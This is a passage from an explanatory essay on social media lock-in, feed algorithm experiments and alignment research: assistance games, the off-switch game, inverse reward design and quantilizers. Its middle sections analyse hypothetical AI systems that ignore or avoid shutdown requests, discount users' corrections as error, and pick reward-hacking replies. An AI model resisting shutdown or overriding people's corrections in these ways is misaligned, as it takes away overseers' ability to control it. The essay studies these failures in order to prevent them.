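The researchers had promised to carry out the shared deactivation at any university where they recruited two thirds of the students, but they didn't come close, so it never took place. They admit that their instructions may have bordered on deception. But students in the Instagram survey put the chance of the deactivation happening at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no keener to keep Instagram, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the negative values. Nobody knows, however, whether students would still be glad of their choice after everyone had been off the platform for a month.

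Wanting a month off together is also different from wanting a world without the product. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, while 60% would have switched it off across campus for four weeks. Some may have just liked the idea of a shared break. For Instagram, 57% of users preferred a world without it, more than the 46% who would have switched it off. The survey evidence for a trap is therefore stronger for Instagram, even though its dollar value was less negative than TikTok's.

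The navigation apps used for comparison also lost $32 in value when the question changed from leaving alone to everyone leaving. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones, which would be real preferences but have little to do with being left out. The wording of the question could also have lowered the answers. If it accounted for the whole $32 and affected social media equally, correcting for it would make TikTok worth $8 to the average user and Instagram worth $26. That correction is probably too large, but it shows that the negative averages are less certain than the finding that being left out matters.

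The students who took part were also self-selected. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who joined preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined, so the figure for both groups together would be about 47%. Bursztyn and colleagues expect that older adults may worry less about missing out. Some of the four economists founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together. This gives them an interest in the result, although they registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

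Finally, the $55 depends on what students believe would happen if they left alone, and they could be wrong. The researchers asked TikTok users who preferred a world without it how they would feel if they alone left. About 35% mentioned missing out, but 33% said they wouldn't mind and 17% expected to benefit. If people overestimate how much they would miss, some could escape by trying a month away.

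Many of these users may also stay for reasons other than missing out. When asked why they still used TikTok, 40% mentioned missing out and 33% mentioned addiction or poor self-control. For Instagram the figures were 76% and 11%, so Instagram looks more like a pure case of the trap.

If everyone left TikTok, many would probably move to another app together. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that other social apps gained more value when TikTok was banned for everyone than when one person deactivated it. A ban could therefore leave people trapped in another app.

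### When switching off changes little

X users can stop using the algorithmic feed without losing touch with their friends. In 2023, the "For you" tab showed posts the algorithm had chosen, while the "Following" tab showed the newest posts from accounts the user followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to keep using it. In total, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

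Before the study began, 1,206 participants had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched the algorithm on with people who kept it off, and people who switched it off with people who kept it on. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
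|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and feelings about the two parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant except those on partisanship and wellbeing. For example, 25% of those who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept it off. None of the effects of switching it off were statistically significant.

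Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises partly from the accounts people follow. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% of those in the algorithmic feed, while the share from news outlets fell from 27% to 11%.

The researchers then checked what these people would have seen in the "Following" tab. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher there than in the feeds of people who had kept the algorithm off. Someone who returned to the chronological feed would therefore still see posts from accounts the algorithm had led her to follow. People who switched the algorithm off also kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

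This may help explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. If an algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, turning it off is a poor test of whether it ever affected them.

But nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study didn't observe whether anyone's new attitudes lasted. It compared two groups, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed may already have differed from the others. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference in effects, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

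The researchers last surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says it is unknown whether the effect persists, grows or fades. X's algorithm has also kept changing since 2023.

The study provides even less evidence about lasting changes in what people want to see. It measured their political opinions and which accounts they followed, but continuing to follow an account takes no effort. A user may still follow an activist because she has come to like his posts, or because she has never bothered to remove him, much as employees stay in their company's default savings plan. In the second case, the list of accounts she follows keeps supplying posts she may no longer want, which has an effect similar to reward lock-in.

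A longer experiment could tell these explanations apart. Researchers could switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, switch it off, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the users. If only that half drifted back to their earlier views over the next few months, the accounts had been sustaining the change. If neither half did, the users themselves had probably changed.

The student can delete TikTok and the X user can switch tabs in seconds. If they stay, a company can infer only that they prefer its product to their current alternative. But the student's alternative is a lunch table where everyone else has seen the videos, and the X user's is a feed full of accounts the algorithm introduced. Neither can choose the alternative she would have had without the product, so staying is poor evidence that she wants the product.

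## Can a system act well while unsure what people want?

Clicks, survey answers, ratings and decisions to stay can all misrepresent what a person wants, so any objective a company writes down will probably be wrong in some cases. Some researchers look for ways to limit the harm this causes. A system might treat the objective as uncertain and let people correct it, or it might pursue the objective less aggressively.

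### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and are both scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its standard mathematical form. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

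A robot that sees a person make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee without adopting her wants as its own. She also has a reason to teach the robot, which may mean making coffee more slowly than she could so that it sees where she keeps the spare beans.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a staple is worth 0.52 to her and a paperclip 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes and gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

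*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should infer from a person's action depends on her whole strategy. If she makes two staples to teach the robot, that suggests a strong preference for staples, but if she is ignoring the robot, it may reflect only a slight one. The robot therefore still needs a model of how her wants lead to her behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it can't get from behaviour alone. The standard game also assumes that her reward function never changes, so it leaves out any incentive the robot has to influence what she wants.

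### The off-switch game

A machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts, the expected value to her is 0.6·10 − 0.4·10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets her decide and she knows which case she is in, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6·10 = 6.

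Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so the expected payoff from deferring is 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e.

| Chance that she decides wrongly | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

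When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting, deferring to a person is better only if she is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Her error rate must be below 40% if the robot is 60% sure of the action, and below 1% if it is 99% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always decides correctly, a robot never does worse by deferring to her, and it does better whenever it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad for her. The result depends on her decision reflecting her interests. If lightning pressed the off switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it. Similarly, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

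The more a system discounts what people say as error, the less reason it has to obey them. Yet present bias, habit and inattention are good reasons to discount some of what people do. Suppose a video service estimates an 80% chance that a subscriber would benefit if it ended her viewing at eleven. If it estimates that she answers such questions wrongly 10% of the time, it should ask her. If the figure is 30%, it should end the programme without asking. If the service is wrong about her, the model that led to its mistake also gives it a reason to ignore her complaint.

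Designers can make a system too unsure of what people want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a system can have little to gain by deferring to a person. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant, Rob, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 0.9·45 = 40.5. Neth points out that Rob may mishear her answer. With these figures, if he mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better to book without asking.

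Neth adds that the argument for deferring assumes a machine maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A designer might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, but such a machine can have a reason to avoid information because it might be misled. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should not be certain that it will update correctly.

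### When the system's model of people is wrong

As a machine learns what someone wants, it becomes more confident and has less reason to defer. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI determined to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to learn which colour people prefer because it is unsure, but it is already certain about making paperclips.

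A video service could make a less dramatic version of the same mistake. Suppose it allows for only two possibilities, that a subscriber wants crime shows or that she wants documentaries. After several months, it assigns a 95% probability to crime shows. When she tries to turn one off, it estimates a 10% chance that she is making a mistake, which is higher than the 5% chance that it is wrong about what she wants, so it keeps playing. She actually wants to sleep, but the service gave that possibility a probability of zero, so no evidence could raise it.

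Defenders of assistance games reply that the trouble comes from leaving out a possible account of what the person wants, not from the learning. If the machine had started with every plausible account, its growing confidence would usually be justified, and it would lose little by ignoring the person's occasional mistakes. They add that wrong assumptions can ruin almost any approach to alignment. Some hope that models of human decision-making will improve quickly enough to keep up with more capable systems.

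This reply is right about the source of the trouble, but people most need an off switch when the designer's other assumptions have failed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a game in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so that the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

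The machine causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than it can earn on average from the other cases. Letting people ask it to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty machine estimates that continuing is better and ignores the request. If the programmers instead make it obey shutdown commands regardless of its estimates, a person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. That person earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

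Even this fails if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the command works. Programmers could try to make it indifferent by giving it exactly the same reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. But then any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would be enough to make the machine avoid it. Carey still thinks verifying one small shutdown module is more realistic than getting an entire model of human values right.

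*Human Control* (2023) states four conditions under which an assistance-game agent is sure to obey a shutdown request. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown when continuing would serve her better. Another is that the agent knows what she has observed. A designer could hardly guarantee either for a product with millions of users.

People may also mislead a system deliberately. If two flatmates share a television that tries to maximise their total enjoyment, each can gain by exaggerating how much she dislikes the other's programmes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of this problem in which people first show their preferences by choosing for themselves, and the robot then acts for the group. Someone who wants to mislead the robot may have to choose things she likes less, and the paper examines how far this discourages her.

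### Treating a written objective as evidence

Designers make mistakes too, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the objective its designer wrote as evidence of what she meant. In the paper's main example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on lawns and dirt tracks and never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives straight into lava when it later meets some.

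Their method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the tests)

This is the noisy-choice model again, with β now measuring how good the designer is at writing objectives. The tests contained no lava, so the engineer's objective would have produced the same behaviour in them whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, and her failure to mention it is no evidence that she didn't mind. If the tests had included lava and she had still left it out of the objective, the robot could reasonably have concluded that lava was harmless.

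Suppose the robot treats the penalty for crossing lava as equally likely to be 0 or 100 points, and a shortcut through the lava saves 5 points. A robot that takes the written objective literally calculates a gain of 5 from the shortcut. A robot that uses inverse reward design calculates an expected value of 0.5·5 + 0.5·(5 − 100) = −45, so it goes around the lava.

Similarly, a company might test a feed on Saturday afternoons and set it to maximise hours watched. A system with information about the test conditions could infer that this objective was a poor guide at two in the morning, because the tests didn't cover times when watching more meant losing sleep.

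Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this inference with cautious planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as choosing the plan with the best worst-case reward. In small grid worlds, the cautious robot did much better than one that followed its objective literally, even when the engineer had given it no label for lava. When one sensor classified a square as grass and another classified it as the target, the cautious robot went to a square that both classified as the target.

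A robot so cautious that it avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good new roads too. The robot also needs a list of the objectives its designer might have had. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method only requires that the robot can assign probabilities to these objectives and update them. This makes the method flexible, but if no objective on a feed's list gives weight to sleep, the feed won't become cautious about keeping people awake.

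### When the objective leaves something out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content feed, raising revenue and engagement quality helped at first and then did harm, because the objective given to the system left out diversity and community wellbeing. They explain the reversal with a measure they call sensitivity, which is the value the designer gains from a small increase in something, divided by the limited resources that increase uses.

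Under the feed's limit on the sum of squares, the sensitivity of a quantity s is 1/(2s). At the start, revenue is 2 and diversity is 6.8, so their sensitivities are 0.25 and 0.07, and trading some diversity for revenue is worthwhile. The sensitivities are equal when both quantities reach 5. By the time revenue is 6 and diversity is 3.7, the sensitivities are 0.08 and 0.14, so the same trade does more harm than good.

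Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this harm has no limit. First, for any level of value the designer might name, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or bring value below that level. This happens, for instance, when each further increase in a quantity brings less benefit relative to the resources it takes. Second, at least one quantity left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings value below whatever level the designer named, regardless of the method or which quantities she included. The loss in the feed example is limited only because no quantity there can fall below zero.

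The theorem assumes that the designer sets the proxy once and doesn't intervene afterwards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can correct the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, she tells the system to increase whatever has the highest sensitivity, and she changes the proxy or stops the system before something else becomes more sensitive.

Suppose she can name only two quantities at a time. She starts with revenue and engagement quality, when the total value of all four quantities is 17.6. If the system raises these two by drawing equally on diversity and wellbeing, all four reach 5 and the total reaches its maximum of 20. If it draws only on diversity, then revenue, engagement quality and diversity all end at about 4.2 while wellbeing stays at 6.8, and she should stop at a total of about 19.5. Regular correction therefore guarantees an improvement but not the best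 result.

The guarantee also requires that the system not waste resources, so that any loss of diversity at least brings a gain in revenue or engagement quality. If the system might destroy diversity for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. It must also change things slowly enough for her to react and not interfere with her corrections.

Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy leaves out, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. But in this example, if diversity and wellbeing stay at 6.8, revenue and engagement quality are already as high as they can be together, so the system can do nothing. The designer would do best to combine the two remedies. She could first let the system trade diversity for revenue with everything else held fixed, then wellbeing for engagement quality, and reach 20.

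All of this requires her to notice when something she left out starts to matter more. Correction also doesn't make wellbeing easier to measure. Based on figures from Stray and colleagues' feed experiment, a platform could check for small changes in wellbeing only a few times a year, while its ranking system can change what people see every day. Regular correction is more practical for harms that show up quickly, for example as a rise in complaints.

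### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A designer can also limit how hard a system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor. She was concerned that a system told to make money on the stock market, for example, might crash the market because nothing in its goal forbids it.

A quantilizer starts with a range of actions the designer considers reasonably safe on average, such as those people normally take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 10%, it discards the bottom 90% and picks from the rest in proportion to how common each action was originally.

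*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives figures that show why this can help. The paper uses them to explain how training on human feedback can go wrong. A chatbot can give three replies:

| Reply | How often the chatbot gives it before training | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
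| "Hack" | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before any optimisation, the average acceptability is 0.743. A system that always picks the highest proxy score gives the hack every time and scores 0.4. A quantilizer would do as follows:

| Fraction it samples from | Chance of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 51% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

The quantilizer is attractive mainly because it limits average harm however bad the proxy is. Sampling from the top fraction q can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. Average harm can therefore rise to at most 1/q times its original level, as long as no action counts as doing negative harm. If viewers lose an average of 2 minutes' sleep a night to human editors' choices, they would lose an average of at most 20 to a feed that sampled from the top tenth of those choices. The designer doesn't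 have to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

The limit depends on the starting range. If the editors' choices were already harmful, ten times that harm could be very bad. The limit also weakens when a system makes many separate choices. Suppose a market crash requires five reckless trades in a row and people make each one 1% of the time. The chance of all five is one in 10 billion. A system that sampled from the top tenth at every step could raise the chance of each trade to 10%, and the chance of a crash to one in 100,000. Sampling whole plans would restore the original limit, but the designer would then need a safe range of plans to sample from.

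*Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of how to choose the acceptable level of risk. In the chatbot example, 51% works well and 2% is disastrous, but the designer could work that out only by knowing how acceptable each reply truly is. A quantilizer can also underuse a good proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, stronger optimisation remains useful when extreme merit is more common than extreme error, so a designer who holds back in that case gives up real benefits.

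### What researchers have built

The most developed assistance-game system is an AI that helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave each player a house to build but hid the plan from the assistant, which had to infer it from the player's actions. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

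A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant didn't know the player's plan. Most of its early attempts to place or remove blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could encourage it to stop the player from building so it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, then uses these estimates to search ahead for useful moves. The researchers trained it with a simulated player based on 18 recorded sessions with five people, and compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert.

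| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated player took | Helpfulness rating from real players (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

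This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of a complicated goal. But the goal was a fixed plan that the player knew exactly. The experiment didn't include players who were unsure whether they wanted a house or who later regretted it, and it didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

Laidlaw and colleagues left training chatbots this way to future work but described how it might be done. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. A chatbot that merely convinced the user it had succeeded would score badly, whereas training on the user's approval would reward it. Someone would still have to write a description of what the user wanted for the judge to use.

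*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier methods, including AssistanceZero, work well in experiments but have not been proven to learn to play optimally. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, so the paper develops learning methods for more limited cases, including games about communication.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents that must decide whether to ask a user what she meant. The agent weighs how much an answer would improve its actions. In Russell's original hotel example, the booking's value to Alice ranges from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If a question annoys her by 1 point, Rob should ask, because asking adds 8. In Neth's version, asking adds only 0.5,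 so Rob should book without asking.

The agent makes this decision using an internal model of the user, which the researchers deliberately made different from the simulated users in their tests. This is more realistic than giving the agent a perfect model. But the simulated users still have a definite intention, while a real user may not know what she wants until the agent asks.

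## What can companies, users and lawmakers do?

Safeguards outside the learning system address different failures, and each leaves some problems unsolved. A timer might help the video subscriber get to bed, but it would do little for the student who stays on TikTok because her friends do, since she would spend the evening wondering what she was missing.

| Problem | Who can act, and how | What remains |
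|---|---|---|
| A company rewards its system for holding or pleasing people | The company can change the objective and say so publicly | Outsiders can't see whether it did |
| A user stays longer than she meant to | She can set limits, and lawmakers can require off switches or better defaults | Many people never change their settings |
| Users can't leave without losing touch with friends | Groups can leave together, and lawmakers can tax use or restrict features that penalise outsiders | Some users want to stay |
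| A measure stops tracking what people want | An independent body can measure the results | Good surveys are slow and expensive |

### What AI companies have promised

According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published about three months after a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

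Return visits are a better measure of success than minutes of use, because they can count a user who gets her lab results explained in two minutes as a success. But they would also count the woman with the companion app, who returns every evening. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. That argument holds only if users can tell help from flattery, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described a flattering chatbot as objective.

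OpenAI also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, with buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It said ChatGPT would soon help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of answering for them. Anyone using ChatGPT can check these changes, but nobody outside the company can check how much weight its training gives to users' ratings. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that an internal memo had set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This didn't break the August promise, which hadn't ruled out such goals.

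Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, using a long document it calls a constitution, first published in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It is fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who just wants working code needn't learn to write it, but Claude should treat her differently if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The companion app that suggested calling a friend did something similar.

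The constitution gives Anthropic no number to maximise on these points, so the standard is hard to game but also hard to check. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and they recommend basing their definitions on human rights law. That could clarify some terms, but human rights law doesn't determine when a lonely person relies too much on a chatbot.

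Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may fall short, and promise to be open about this, for example in the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has also published its own test results on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide. A company that runs its own tests can choose which ones to report, although Anthropic has released some unflattering evidence. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, one of Anthropic's preference models did no better than chance at choosing replies that protected users' judgement. The company also has a commercial interest in people using Claude more, and Askell and Carlsmith call Claude's commercial success central to Anthropic's mission.

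Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that Microsoft published for public consultation in September 2026, concentrates on a different danger. The 37-page draft aims to keep people in control of very capable AI and will guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

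Those rules address the failure in the off-switch game, where a machine ignores an order to stop. A companion app could obey every such order and still make its user reluctant to give one. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no practice to compare it with.

Outsiders can test all these companies' models by sending them the same prompts, as both Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann did. These tests can detect flattery in a reply, but not whether a user has stopped phoning her friends.

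### What users can do for themselves

Most platforms offer some control over the feed, but some controls work better than others. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation studied YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. A user who tried the weaker button and saw little change might reasonably conclude that none of the buttons work.

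Many people never use the controls. When Gauthier and colleagues' experiment began, about a quarter of the participants were already using X's chronological feed, and people who volunteer for a study of feeds may be unusually interested in them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. In the Compass trial, people whose tool didn't prompt them rarely revised their requests.

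Time limits work better when users can't cancel them at the moment of temptation. If a user can lift a limit in seconds, it holds only if she resists the impulse it was meant to control. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, changes to limits took effect the next day, and use fell by 16%. TikTok gives teenagers a 60-minute limit that they can extend by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024, TikTok's time-limit tool reduced use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The studies covered different people, so the ease of overriding the limit may not explain the whole difference.

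Apps can also make leaving harder than it should be. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. A user who replies out of politeness or irritation then appears more engaged in the company's records.

Since 2018, European law has given people the right to take their personal data to another service. This is useful for photographs or a playlist, but the student's friends would still be on the old service. Moving data can also carry over problems from the old service. If an X user took her list of followed accounts to a new network, it would include the activists X's algorithm had led her to follow. Reviewing the list first would help, but few people are likely to do that for hundreds of accounts.

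### The law in December 2026

| Law | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | The largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Companies must let people switch off addictive features |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Passed in 2024, effective 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules | No feeds based on a minor's data without a parent's consent |
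| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must follow rules on disclosure, suicide and minors |

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design violated the Digital Services Act. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), the features at issue were infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

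The Digital Fairness Act would apply to many more businesses. It and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Neither is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

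Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and some interactions with AI. 张 reports that users could also switch off functions that simulate a relationship with an AI to keep them talking. Another article would ban manipulative interfaces outright. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. A company could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into staying, even if she never bought anything. The proposal also addresses subscriptions that are hard to leave. Stanciuc (2026) describes a similar off switch for these in *Digital Fairness Act*.

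The Commission considered requiring companies to leave attention-maximising features off unless a user switched them on. It rejected this partly because the change might disrupt business models and people's experience of the products. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises that decision. It cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not typical of the public.

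The savings plans are better evidence for her view, because most workers kept whichever default their company had chosen. If people treat autoplay the same way, an off switch would affect a small minority of viewers, while an off-by-default rule would affect most. The difference would probably be smaller for autoplay, because viewers would notice its absence every evening, and few people think about their pension every day.

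Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners. Companies made refusing cookies tedious, and the annoyance became an argument against privacy law. The proposal's ban on interface designs that undermine compliance might prevent this if regulators enforced it quickly.

New York's law goes further than an off switch, but only for minors. A 15-year-old could still see posts from accounts she follows, but a platform would need a parent's consent to rank her feed using data about her, or to notify her about it between midnight and 6 a.m. Few parents use Instagram's parental supervision, which suggests that many wouldn't get round to consenting, so the restricted feed would become the usual one.

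California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Chatbots must remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. A minor who talks to a companion for half an hour every night would never see the reminder, although she might depend heavily on the companion after a year. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement, which came closest to addressing what the chatbots are designed to optimize.

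Courts can also act without a new law on design. In March 2026, according to 张, a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said their apps had been addictive since her childhood, and awarded $6 million. In a lawsuit, a court can consider what a product did to a person instead of whether it included a particular feature, but lawsuits usually come after the harm.

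### Measures for whole groups

If the student switched off her feed or closed her account, her friends would still spend lunch discussing the videos. In their policy paper, Bursztyn and colleagues recommend measures that change what other people do or reduce the harm of being left out.

Their results most directly support restricting features that penalise non-users, such as TikTok's hiding of comments from them. If everyone could read the comments, users would lose less by leaving, and people who had never joined would benefit too. Regulators could also require apps to send fewer notifications by default, or only certain kinds, and let users turn the rest back on.

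The economists also discuss a tax on use. Their campus experiment suggests why its effect on a student could depend on what her friends do. The average user gains $55 from having an account while others use TikTok, and $39 once they have left, so she would respond to a four-week tax as follows:

| Tax | If her friends are using TikTok | If her friends have left |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | She stays | She goes back |
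| $45 | She stays and pays | She keeps away |
| $60 | She leaves | She keeps away |

If everyone were like her, a $45 tax alone would not end the trap and would only take money from students who were already unhappy to be there. A shared break alone would not last, since each student would gain $39 by returning. But if the students took a break together while the tax was in place, none of them would have a reason to go back.

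Real users differ, so a smaller tax would persuade some to leave and make leaving easier for others. It would also cost people who enjoy the app. Bursztyn and colleagues add that platforms might hide the tax from users or pay them to offset it, and that lawmakers would have to decide whether to tax all use or only heavy use. A tax on TikTok alone could send people to another app.

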